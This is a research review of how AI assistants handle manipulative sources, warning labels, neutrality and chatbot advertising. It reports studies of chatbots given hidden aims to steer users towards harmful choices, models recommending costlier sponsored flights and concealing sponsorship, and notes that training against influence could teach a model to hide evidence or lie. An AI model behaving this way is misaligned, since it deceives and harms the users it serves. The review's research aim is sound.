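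Leaving the source out avoids interrupting the user, and spam filters have shown that people accept this for obvious junk. Spam filters also keep a spam folder, so that users can recover a genuine message. An assistant could do the same by keeping a list of the pages it left out. For the phishing email, saying nothing is risky unless the assistant also moves the email out of the inbox, since the user may come across it later without a warning.

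A good flag often combines two of these forms. A flag on the supplement article can mention both the missing evidence and the links to the manufacturer's shop. For the email, the assistant should say that the sender is fake and tell the user what to do instead, such as opening the bank's own app.

A warning's wording and placement also affect how well it works. In one experiment in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, the label "Manipulated" lowered belief in a post by 0.27 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "AI-Generated" by 0.14, though the difference between "False" and "AI-Generated" was not statistically significant. *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions* reports that "disputed" works less well than "rated false", and that labels seem to work better immediately after the content than before it. A mistaken warning does more harm when it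 is strongly worded, so an assistant should use strong wording only when it has strong evidence, such as an email that claims to be from a bank but comes from an address that doesn't belong to the bank.

### The DISARM experiment

In October 2026, Smith, Eslami and colleagues reported in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* that warnings shown during a conversation had a large effect. They had 488 American adults ask a chatbot for advice. The chatbot, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had a hidden and harmful goal, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. Participants rated a statement related to their topic from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging seven to ten messages with the chatbot.

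Of the participants, 250 had an ordinary chat and the other 238 used DISARM, an interface that exposes the chatbot's tactics. After the third reply, a notice interrupted the DISARM users to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labeled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants who opened a reply saw the manipulative phrase highlighted, along with the tactic's name, its possible effect on them and the hidden incentive behind it. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation.

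Beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without disclosures and 3.3 points with them, or 78% less. After adjusting for topic, Smith and colleagues estimated the difference at 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3).

DISARM also lowered trust in the chatbot's good intentions from 5.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale. Willingness to act on its advice fell too, but by less. About 40% of participants' messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. Participants disputed its claims roughly six times as often as they questioned its motives.

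The experiment has no condition with an honest chatbot, so it can't show whether people would also reject good advice that was flagged by mistake. It also can't show which part of DISARM worked. The tags named tactics, but participants could also learn about the hidden incentive, and learning about it may have mattered more.

Every flag in the experiment also relied on information that a real assistant would not have. The chatbot chose a tactic before writing each reply, and DISARM based its flags on that choice. Smith and colleagues had first tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with scores between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's labels agreed with theirs even less, scoring at most 0.11, so the team abandoned the method.

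The 12-point benefit doesn't apply to an assistant that flags the supplement article, because the manipulator in this experiment was the chat agent itself. The chatbot could adapt its arguments over several turns. An article presents its arguments only once, and the assistant can leave the manipulative wording out of its answer, so there is probably less influence for a flag to remove. The assistant also has no access to the author's plan, so some of its flags would be wrong.

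In one respect, a flag on a page should be easier to act on than DISARM's warnings. DISARM cast doubt on the only adviser in the conversation and gave participants nobody else to ask. An assistant that flags the supplement article discredits only one of five sources, and can give the hospital's advice instead. Researchers could test such flags directly by showing people an assistant's answers with and without a flag on the same planted article, and by including mistaken flags on honest articles.

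### Why general warnings have mixed results

General warnings are easier to provide because they require no detector. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked with chatbots that were trying to change their political views. Before the conversation, some participants read a short notice that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information selectively. The notice reduced attitude change by 48%, or about 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100 when the researchers pooled the results in points. Telling participants which way the chatbot would argue had no significant additional effect.

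*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot, but it didn't make them less sure that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship.

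One possible explanation is that people find it easier to discount an argument about housing policy than praise for their own behaviour. If so, a general warning might work better against the supplement article than against a page that tells readers they were right to distrust their doctor. But the experiments also used different models and differently worded warnings, so the subject may not be the reason.

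A general warning could also make people discount good evidence. *Just the Facts* is somewhat reassuring. Its chatbot reduced conspiracy beliefs by 9.1 points when participants were told that it would try to change their minds, close to the 10.9 points when they were not told. The experiment could reliably detect only a difference of more than half the effect, so a reduction like the one Orchinik and Rand found is unlikely but not ruled out. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, some chatbots used facts and others used emotional appeals. The warning's effect did not vary significantly across conditions, so it may have weakened factual arguments too.

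These studies also show that asking users whether they trust an assistant less is a poor way to test a warning. Ibrahim and colleagues' banner lowered trust but didn't reduce the chatbot's influence, while Orchinik and Rand's notice reduced the influence without measurably lowering participants' trust in AI.

### Warning fatigue and unflagged pages

Users may stop noticing warnings they see often. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research that found this with computer security warnings. They also interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version of DISARM and found its permanent panel of detected tactics overwhelming. These people rarely used the panel, and they thought repeated warnings could become a burden. The final version therefore interrupts only once and leaves the details for users to open. Since the main experiment covered a single conversation, it can't show whether the protection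 would last for months.

Fatigue is probably worse when most flags are wrong. A user who has checked ten flags and found seven or eight mistaken has good reason to ignore the next one, which may be about the phishing email. Wrongly flagging one page can therefore do harm beyond that page, which is another reason to save flags for high stakes.

Warnings can also make people trust content without warnings more. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans a mixture of true and false headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Compared with a control group, these participants rated the headlines with warnings as somewhat less accurate and the headlines without warnings, including the false ones, as somewhat more accurate.

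Pennycook and colleagues used Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to show that this reaction can be rational. Suppose a user thinks that 80% of web pages are honest and that the assistant catches 90% of the manipulative ones without ever flagging an honest one. The user would then conclude that an unflagged page has a 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), or about 98%, chance of being honest. If the assistant actually catches only 30%, the correct figure is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 85%. The user's reasoning is sound, but it overestimates how many manipulative pages the assistant catches. Restricting flags to high-stakes pages may make this mistake more common, because users won't know which pages the assistant chose not to flag.

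In a second experiment, which measured willingness to share headlines, Pennycook and colleagues removed the effect by also labelling some true headlines "TRUE". People could then see that nobody had checked the unlabelled headlines. An assistant can do much the same in a sentence by telling the user that it compared the nine-in-ten figure with the trial summary but did not check the claims in the forum thread.

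## Should an assistant stay neutral or argue for its user?

An assistant that compares the nine-in-ten figure with the trial summary does more than report what it read. How much further it should go depends on its role. A conduit relays what is on a page, a neutral reporter attributes the claims and adds other views, a critical reader assesses the evidence, and an advocate argues for the user's interests.

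### Arguments for each role

An assistant that works as a conduit relays a page's content faithfully and leaves all the judging to the user. People already accept this role in translators. A translator who softened a speech out of dislike for the speaker would be doing a bad job, and listeners who didn't know the language couldn't correct for it. Working as a conduit makes most sense when the user chose the page, because an assistant that picked five pages out of thousands has already judged them.

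Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that some neutrality is still worth pursuing, because it respects people's freedom to make up their own minds and because it is often hard to know which political view is best. An assistant that reports several views also does less damage than one that argues for its own view, if that view is wrong.

A critical reader checks what the user has no time to check. It judges evidence, so it needs to know little about what the user wants from life. It can find that no trial supports the nine-in-ten figure without deciding how much the user should care about money or pain.

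Advocacy is attractive because the people behind the content an assistant reads already have advocates. A manufacturer can pay copywriters and search consultants, while a user with knee pain has only the assistant. If others argue for their own side, a neutral assistant may leave its user at a disadvantage.

### Three cases

Two more invented texts help test the roles. In an email, a charity tells the user about Rosa, who was blind from cataracts until a £30 operation let her see her grandson's face. The story and the price are true, and the charity wrote the email to make readers cry. In a manifesto, a political party promises free bus travel, paid for by a tax on second homes. It says that fares have doubled in ten years, which is true only in the capital, and that the tax would cover the whole cost, although the country's budget office estimates that it would cover half.

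| Role | Supplement advertisement | Charity appeal | Party manifesto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduit | "Nine in ten buyers walked without pain within two weeks." | "Rosa was blind until a £30 operation let her see her grandson. You can help someone like her today." | "Fares have doubled, so the party will make buses free and tax second homes to pay for it." |
| Neutral reporter | "One review reports that nine in ten buyers lost their pain. The hospital's advice is more cautious." | "The charity asks for £30 for a cataract operation. Some donors prefer causes closer to home." | "The party wants free buses and a tax on second homes. Its opponents would rather keep taxes down." |
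| Critical reader | "I found no evidence for the nine-in-ten figure." | "The charity's accounts support the £30 figure." | "Fares have doubled only in the capital, and the tax would cover about half the cost." |
| Advocate | "Don't buy it. The hospital's exercises are free." | "You're saving for a deposit, so I wouldn't give this month." | "You take the bus and own one home, so this party would leave you better off." |

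The conduit completely fails the user with knee pain. The neutral reporter does little better, since it presents an unsupported figure and a hospital's advice as two opinions. The critical reader and the advocate both protect the user, and they hardly differ here because almost anyone with a sore knee wants less pain and no wasted money.

The charity appeal is hard for a critical reader because every claim in it is true, so only the emotion is left to object to. But Rosa's blindness is the reason to give, and a reader who feels pity has not necessarily been tricked. An assistant that treated all emotional language as a warning sign would reduce the appeal to the price of surgery and penalise an honest charity. The neutral reporter looks for an opposing side that the user may not need. The advocate does worst, because on a narrow view of the user's interests nobody should ever give to charity.

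The conduit is useful to a voter who wants to know what the party's manifesto promises, but it repeats two false claims. The critical reader catches both. Evidence can't settle whether free buses are worth a new tax, so the neutral reporter handles that question better. The advocate assumes that people should vote for whatever saves them money, and many voters would object to that more than to a mistake about bus fares.

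An assistant's role should therefore depend more on the kind of claim than on the kind of page. It can assess factual claims critically, report disagreements about values neutrally, and recommend a choice when the user asks for one. A good answer about the manifesto would correct the two false claims and let the voter judge the argument about taxes.

### OpenAI's default of objectivity

OpenAI has long wanted its models to be objective, but it has changed its position on persuasion. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, Mowshowitz lists the defaults in the first version of the Spec, from 2024, which include "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Taken literally, the second of these would stop an assistant from telling a user who believed the nine-in-ten figure that the trials don't support it. A reader commenting on the article suggested that models should lean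 towards supporting decisions and say openly when they are trying to persuade.

In October 2026, OpenAI dropped most of its detailed guidance on style but kept objectivity as one of its stronger defaults. According to Newsroom America, a user or operator can request an answer from a certain viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one based only on a guess about what would please them.

Suppose a user has talked for months about campaigning for a party. They upload its manifesto, which proposes a tax to fund free buses, and ask whether the sums add up. The assistant should tell them that the tax would cover about half the cost, just as it would tell an opponent of the party. If the user asks for the best case for free buses to use in a speech, the assistant can write it.

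The default guards against flattery, which Constantin notes has drawn growing criticism of chatbots. It also limits another part of the new Spec, which tells the model to use memories and past conversations to understand what people want. An assistant that remembers that the user has a bus pass can reasonably begin its summary with transport policy, but that memory doesn't justify praising the policy.

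Operators can ask for a perspective too, and users may not see the request. A political party could build a campaign app whose assistant always argues for its manifesto. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI promises never to use system messages (the background instructions for a conversation) to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec are too easy. The complaint is about the Spec as a whole, but it matters for objectivity because people often hint that they want a particular viewpoint without quite asking for it. A request for a one-sided speech is an easy case. A harder one is a user who writes "I've voted for them all my life, help me see why this is a good plan", which half asks for one-sided help. A worked answer to that message would teach a model more than an obvious case would.

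### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no assistant can fully achieve it. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, so it favours some views. Moderate views are also a political position, so the midpoint between left and right isn't neutral. Saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. No one can confirm that an answer was neutral either, because its consequences are uncertain and nobody can fully know the intentions of the assistant's makers.

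Neutrality faces technical obstacles as well. Models learn from text and human ratings that contain political bias. Their answers also vary at random, so a model that was neutral on average could still be biased in a particular conversation.

These arguments rule out little more than perfect neutrality. A referee can be committed to fair play without being on either team. Fisher and colleagues themselves follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to approximate it.

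Four of these approaches apply to a single answer, in which the assistant can refuse, avoid the question by giving related facts, present every reasonable view, or take a side and label the bias. Three more apply to the assistant's behaviour as a whole. It can treat all users alike, mirror each user's leanings, or come with a public account of its biases. The last approach is a market with many assistants that lean in different directions.

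Each approach has drawbacks. If someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools, an assistant that avoids the question by giving the current share, 30%, may seem to endorse it. Mirroring the user's views suits individual users but may reinforce their biases, and OpenAI's default forbids it unless the user asks. Presenting every reasonable view requires somebody to decide which views are reasonable, and it can make weak views look as credible as strong ones.

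Authors can exploit this false balance. The supplement's manufacturer can get a neutral assistant to report that opinions differ by having enough articles online, without winning an argument about the trials.

Assistants can also create false balance on their own. Fisher and colleagues asked four models about rights in the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, expecting direct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views in 68.8% of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7%, while GPT-4o answered directly 64.6% of the time. On contested political questions, where the researchers did want several views, GPT-4o presented them in 99.3% of its answers. GPT-4o labelled all the answers, including its own, and human checkers agreed with only 75% of its labels in a small sample. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

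*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes measuring balance by "maximum equal approval". Researchers ask people on each side of a dispute whether an answer fairly includes their view, then choose the answer with the highest level of approval that every side reaches. Suppose 90% of a party's supporters and 40% of its opponents approve of one answer about free buses, 70% of each group approve of a second, and 50% of each approve of a third. The rule picks the second answer.

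This rule suits the disagreement about taxes. It would work badly for the supplement, because its sellers would help decide whether an answer was fair to them. Even on the manifesto, supporters might reject an answer that corrected the claim about fares. Stray recommends the rule as a default when nobody has more specific knowledge, and clinical trial results are that kind of knowledge.

### The case for agent advocates

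*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) argues that AI agents should represent their users. It compares intermediaries by whether they act for one party, as a lawyer does, or go back and forth between several, as a matchmaker does; by whether they advance their client's interests or someone else's; and by how much control they have over what the parties can do. It classifies today's big online platforms as self-interested go-betweens with a great deal of control.

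Kapoor and colleagues expect "platform agents", which platform companies would build on the same pattern, to become the norm because these companies already have the users, data and money. A platform agent that browsed the web for people would control both what they read and how they see it. The researchers think this would very likely reshape users' beliefs and desires over time, especially since the agent would know each user as well as a close friend does.

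An "agent advocate" would act only for its user and could run on the user's device or in an encrypted private cloud. It could read a platform's pages and bring back the information without the tracking and targeted advertising. To make such agents practical, Kapoor and colleagues call for public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own, open standards that let agents work together, and regulation to stop platforms from shutting out competitors.

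Kapoor and colleagues consider the objections that platform agents might never become reliable enough to matter, that websites might block them, and that people might prefer them for their convenience. They reply that even some of the risks would justify promoting an alternative. The doubt about reliability has also weakened since 2025, as agents have become much more capable.

The objection that agent advocates aren't feasible is harder to answer. Nobody knows how to make an agent reliably loyal, companies that build advocates will face the same commercial temptations as the platforms, and earlier attempts to decentralise technology have often failed. Kapoor and colleagues reply that agents can work across platforms, so a small company could offer a useful one even if all the user's friends stayed on their current platforms. This explains why agents might succeed where earlier projects failed,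 but it doesn't make them loyal, and the supplement advertisement could still fool an independent agent.

Advocates would also do little about criminals who misuse agents, or about failures that arise when many agents interact. Kapoor and colleagues accept this, but still call advocates with suitable safeguards a "pareto improvement", a change that makes some people better off and nobody worse off. That seems too strong, because platforms would lose revenue, and Kapoor and colleagues concede that a decentralised economy of agents would be riskier.

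A lawyer presents only the client's side in court, but should tell the client in private if the case is weak. Similarly, an assistant can argue as hard as honesty allows when it negotiates a refund with the supplement's manufacturer. But it should read critically when it tells the user whether the supplement works, because a one-sided answer would mislead the person it is supposed to help.

### Interests and wishes

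An advocate has to know its user's interests. In the charity case, the advocate assumed that the user's savings mattered most, but the user may care more about restoring someone's sight than about buying a home a little sooner. An advocate also can't rely on what users want to hear, since someone in pain may want to hear that the supplement works.

The passage on paternalism that Mowshowitz quotes from the new Spec would allow the assistant to mention the user's savings goal, then help with the donation if the user still wants to give. The assistant needs only the user's stated goal to do this, but to advise against the gift it would need a view on how much people should care about strangers.

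### When the assistant becomes a persuader

An assistant that tells its user "Don't buy it" is trying to change the user's mind, just as the advertisement is. Stray explains that trying to avoid this by training a model to have no effect on what people believe would backfire. The training would penalise every change of mind, including changes for good reasons, so the model would learn to hide evidence or even lie to keep people's beliefs where they were. For example, it would not tell a user who already believed in the supplement about the disappointing trials.

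If assistants can't avoid influencing people, it matters how strong their influence is. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human-written content in experiments. In most experiments on persuasive chatbots, however, researchers pay people to discuss a topic with a chatbot instructed to change their minds.

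Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared persuasion hidden in everyday use of an assistant with a single, openly persuasive conversation. They built an assistant with web search and other features of commercial products, and 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version that argued in passing against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) when a conversation offered a natural opening. The rest used an unmodified assistant, and some of these people then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

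Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues estimate that these effects would amount to 1 and 21 percentage points in a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month.

The hidden persuasion had few opportunities to work. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform to create more openings, but basic income still never came up in conversation for 40% of the hidden-persuasion group. If the persuasion didn't affect these people, its average effect on the other 60% was 0.034 / 0.6, or about 0.06. That is still only about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is less persuasive than a whole discussion.

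Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that persuasive chatbots pose to democracies. That is reasonable for subjects people seldom raise, but someone who asks about a manifesto has already raised the subject. In a test closer to this situation, they paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave some of them a favourable view and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A slanted answer to a question people have asked may therefore matter much more than a passing remark.

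The charity appeal raises a different question, because the charity wants people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 14,779 British adults talked for about seven minutes with leading models that argued for one of eight real petitions. In the second experiment, the conversations increased the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points, and the share who gave their charity earnings to the organisation behind the petition, instead of to another charity, by 6.1 points.

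Information about the issue changed attitudes more than any other strategy but had the smallest effect on petition signing, at 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies, including emotional appeals, had the largest effect on signing, at 23.7 points. If the strategies affect donations in the same way, an assistant that kept the facts about Rosa and left out the emotion might still preserve much of the appeal's effect. The comparison is loose because these models were trying to persuade people, and signing a petition takes little effort.

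Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how far the conversations changed attitudes and how far they changed behaviour. With only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, the result is a reason not to judge an assistant's influence only by how much it changes beliefs. The conversations mainly affected the behaviour of people who already supported the cause, so an assistant could prompt a sympathetic user to donate without changing their opinion of the charity.

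This evidence is a reason to restrict how an assistant argues. If the assistant answers the supplement advertisement's false urgency with alarm of its own ("this company is after your money"), it may save the user £20, but it bypasses the user's judgment just as the advertisement does. Telling the user what the trials found also persuades, but it gives them reasons they can check.

### One assistant's judgment and public debate

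An assistant used by millions can push them all the same way, whereas friends, though often biased, lean in different directions for different people. Stray describes an experiment by Potter and colleagues in early 2024, in which people talked about politics with several models. The conversations made them up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, although the researchers had only told the models to include their own thoughts. Stray notes that this is more than Donald Trump's margin in the popular vote that year. What people say after one conversation is a poor guide to how they will vote, but switching to another of these models would not have given them an opposing view.

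Fisher and colleagues suggest a market of assistants with different leanings, each labeled with its political biases, so that people could compare assistants as they compare newspapers. However, most models at the time leaned liberal, and many users won't consult a second assistant. If they choose the one that agrees with them, public debate may split into camps instead of narrowing. Labels may not protect people either, since Fisher and colleagues cite research in which a biased model influenced people even when they knew about its bias.

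An assistant that gives the party's supporters and opponents the same answer gives it to the whole country, so treating all users alike doesn't solve the problem. This is tolerable when the answer is about bus fares, because a journalist or a rival party can look up the figures and expose a mistake. Nobody can check a voting recommendation that way, so an assistant with millions of users has good reason not to volunteer one.

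## What changes when the assistant's maker earns money from advertising?

People who take an assistant's advice usually assume that nobody paid for it. In the knee-pain example, the supplement's manufacturer paid for a disguised review, and the assistant's maker earned nothing if the user bought the supplement. A maker that sells advertising can profit from the same purchase. This gives it the kind of conflict of interest that Lange considers disloyal even when it harms no user.

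### Who pays whom

The manufacturer's advertisement could appear in three places, and each has a different effect on the maker's incentives.

| Where the advertisement appears | Who gets the manufacturer's money | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| On a page the assistant reads | The website or the reviewer | Only what the assistant passes on, unless the user opens the page |
| Beside the answer, with a label | The assistant's maker | The answer and the advertisement as separate items |
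| Inside the answer | The maker or the operator | A recommendation that may look like any other advice |

A maker that sells advertising has an extra reason to catch the disguised review, because a manufacturer that can get into answers for free has less need to buy space beside them. Labelled advertisements create a subtler problem, because the maker earns more if the user still wants to buy something after reading the answer, and a user who learns that the hospital's exercises are free is less likely to.

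Paid recommendations inside the answer are the most worrying form of advertising, since users can't tell them from advice unless the assistant discloses the payment. Ordinary tests of a model's ability might not reveal them. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that telling models to serve ads while answering lowered their scores by only about 2% on some benchmarks.

### How ChatGPT and its rivals carry advertising

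In February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads to logged-in American adults on ChatGPT's free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that each ad is labeled and visually separate from the answer. The system matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier reactions to ads. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) reports that a custom language model infers what the user wants over several turns and runs an auction among advertisers.

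Advertisers receive totals of views and clicks but can't read the chats. Users can turn off personalisation, and they can avoid ads by paying for a more expensive plan or accepting fewer free messages.

By the end of August, ChatGPT's ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported totals of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. At the August rate, ChatGPT earned less than a dollar a year from ads for each of its more than one billion weekly users, so OpenAI could still gain much more from advertising.

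The user with knee pain shouldn't see an ad beside the answer, because OpenAI said when it started testing ads that it would keep them away from topics such as health and politics. But this rule limits which conversations can show ads, not which companies can advertise. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) names WeightWatchers and a wellness brand called Dose among the advertisers. So a supplement manufacturer might still reach the same user during a chat about recipes.

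Some newer ad formats let users talk to an AI agent that represents the advertiser. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents" in September 2026, in which people who click on an ad can talk to an agent sponsored by the business. They move from an assistant that is supposed to serve them to one that works for the seller, and their trust in the first may carry over to the second.

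Google brought advertising to its AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, *Just Ask for a Table*, 2026). It uses both the query and the text of the generated answer to choose the ads (Ji, Xu and Feng, *Monetizing Intelligence*, 2026). Microsoft uses signals from conversations with its Copilot assistant to make ads more relevant. Meta uses people's interactions with its AI features to personalise ads across its apps, so a conversation can help sell advertising even if no ad appears beside the answer.

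### What OpenAI's promise covers

In January 2026, before the first ads appeared, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads would not influence answers. It also said that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and that it puts user trust ahead of revenue. The Model Spec similarly forbids the models to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself.

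That rule covers only OpenAI's own revenue, so it doesn't stop a travel site that uses one of OpenAI's models from telling the model to favour airlines that pay commission. If answers that encourage buying happened to score better on whatever the company measures, training could also favour those answers without the model having revenue as a goal.

Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps its promise. In March, OpenAI reported that ads hadn't affected its measures of consumer trust and that users seldom dismissed the ads. But a bias in the answers wouldn't change those results if users didn't notice it. A better test would be to ask the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads and compare the recommendations, though this would miss any bias that affected both.

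Advertising can make an assistant less useful even if advertisers don't influence its answers. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which people trusted an AI less when a product they had asked for carried an advertising disclosure. They also cite a survey of 1,000 American users in which 27% said they would be less willing to use personalisation if the assistant had ads. Users who hold back information for this reason will get advice that fits them less well.

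### Sponsored recommendations in flight bookings

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when a company's interests conflict with the user's. In one task, the model works for a flight-booking site with three sponsoring airlines and helps a user get to Mumbai. It can offer a flight from a sponsor for $1,200–1,500 or one from a non-sponsor for $500–700, on comparable schedules. The site's instructions encourage but don't require the model to favour sponsors.

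According to the marketing company Goodie, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments with ten models that have downloadable weights and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They ran each task 100 times per model.

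| What the model did | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended the more expensive sponsored flight | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Brought up a sponsored flight after the user had chosen another airline | 42% | 45% |
| Failed to disclose the sponsorship clearly when it did so | 72% | 69% |
| Promoted a study tool to a user with a maths problem | 68% | 31% |
| Promoted a payday lender to a user in financial distress | 95.8% | 100% |

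The rate for the first task ranged from 17% for Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. The user's wealth affected the rate far more than the site's commission did. When Maier and colleagues raised the commission from 1% to 20%, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate changed by at most 7 percentage points, but it rose by about 80 points when they raised the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000. The model apparently recommended the expensive flight because the user could afford it, although a rich user has no more reason than a poorer one to pay double for a similar journey.

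The payday-loan result is alarming, but the scoring was crude. Maier and colleagues counted any reply that named one of the lenders or used a phrase such as "payday loan", even if it advised against borrowing. They checked 30 random replies and put the overcount below 2%, which implies that they found no errors. But a sample of 30 could contain no errors even if nearly 10% of all replies were wrongly counted. The rate would still be above 85% after correcting for an error of that size.

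### What one extra sentence changed

Maier and colleagues then tried adding a short instruction to the user's message in the flight task. These are the shares of replies that still recommended the sponsored flight:

| Added instruction | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |
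| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |

The paper's title overstates the table's importance. The most effective instruction combined a table with an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and the second part worked nearly as well alone. Asking for independent advice was much less effective, perhaps because it left the model to decide what good advice was.

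This trick works for flights because the user can choose between two similar options by price. A user comparing knee supplements has no equally simple rule, and the table would contain only the facts the assistant chose to include. The user also has to suspect that a sponsor is involved.

An operator that wanted to protect its customers could change its instructions to the model. When Maier and colleagues told GPT-4o to act only in the customer's interest, its rate fell from 45% to 26%. They conclude that a short addition by the user works better than a rewrite by the operator, but the comparison isn't quite fair, since only the user's version told the model which flight to pick.

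### Disagreements between AI judges

The rates above also depend on which AI model judged the replies. Maier and colleagues used GPT-4o, as the original study had, and then had two other models classify the same 1,000 replies. GPT-4o classified 47% as recommending the sponsored flight, compared with 65% for gpt-oss-120b and 71% for GPT-4o mini. The classifications differed even more on whether a reply hid the sponsorship. The share was about a third with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and 5% with gpt-oss-120b.

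Hidden faults in the software caused larger errors. In an early version, one judge model used up its length limit on private reasoning and returned nothing. The software recorded those replies as unclear, which lowered the apparent rate of sponsored recommendations to 4.7%. In another version, the judge model could read the tested model's private reasoning. Because the words "Sponsoring Partners" appeared there, it marked the sponsorship as disclosed to the user. This lowered the measured rate of concealment to 3%, whereas the original study had reported about 96%.

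Anyone who saw only one of these faulty results could have confidently drawn the wrong conclusion about the models' honesty. The effect of the extra sentence is much more certain, because all three judges agreed that fewer than 2% of the open-weight models' replies recommended the sponsor when given the table instruction.

### Assistants with hidden aims

A biased recommendation harms users only if they follow it and the recommended option is a poor choice. The sponsored e-books in Salvi and colleagues' experiment were no worse than the others on average, but in *Human Decision-Making Is Susceptible to AI-Driven Manipulation*, Sabour and colleagues (2025) tested choices that were bad for the user.

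In one experiment, 233 people discussed decisions with one of three AI agents. One tried to benefit the user, another had a hidden aim of steering the user towards a harmful option, and a third combined the same kind of aim with explicit psychological tactics. In financial decisions such as purchases, 35.8% of people shifted towards harmful options after talking to the agent that tried to benefit them, compared with 62.3% for the agent with only the hidden aim and 59.6% for the one that also used the tactics.

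The estimates are rough because the groups were small, but they are consistent with Google DeepMind's finding that instructions to manipulate did not make Gemini significantly more persuasive on public policy. A company that told its assistant to sell a product but banned manipulative tactics might therefore harm its users about as much as one that allowed them.

### Whose benefit an auction counts

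Researchers have started to design auctions for advertising in AI answers. These auctions usually aim to maximise "welfare", but the formulas for welfare can leave out the user.

In the design that Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, the assistant first writes an answer without ads. Advertisers have already submitted finished ads and bids for broad categories, such as hotels or airlines. The system estimates how well each category fits each gap between parts of the answer, and uses this to calculate what the gap is worth to an advertiser:

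Value of a gap = sum over categories of (bid for the category × probability that the category fits the gap)

The system chooses the set of ads with the highest total value. Each winner pays the value that other advertisers lose because its ad was chosen. This method, called a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, gives advertisers little reason to misstate what an ad is worth to them.

Suppose an answer about sore knees has one gap, with a 0.7 probability of fitting health products and 0.2 of fitting sportswear. A supplement manufacturer bids £1 for health products, so the gap is worth 70p to it. A shoe shop bids £2 for sportswear, so the gap is worth 40p to the shop. The manufacturer wins and pays 40p, the amount the gap was worth to the shop. Xu and colleagues define welfare as the total gains of the advertisers and the platform, which here is 70p: 30p for the manufacturer and 40p for the platform.

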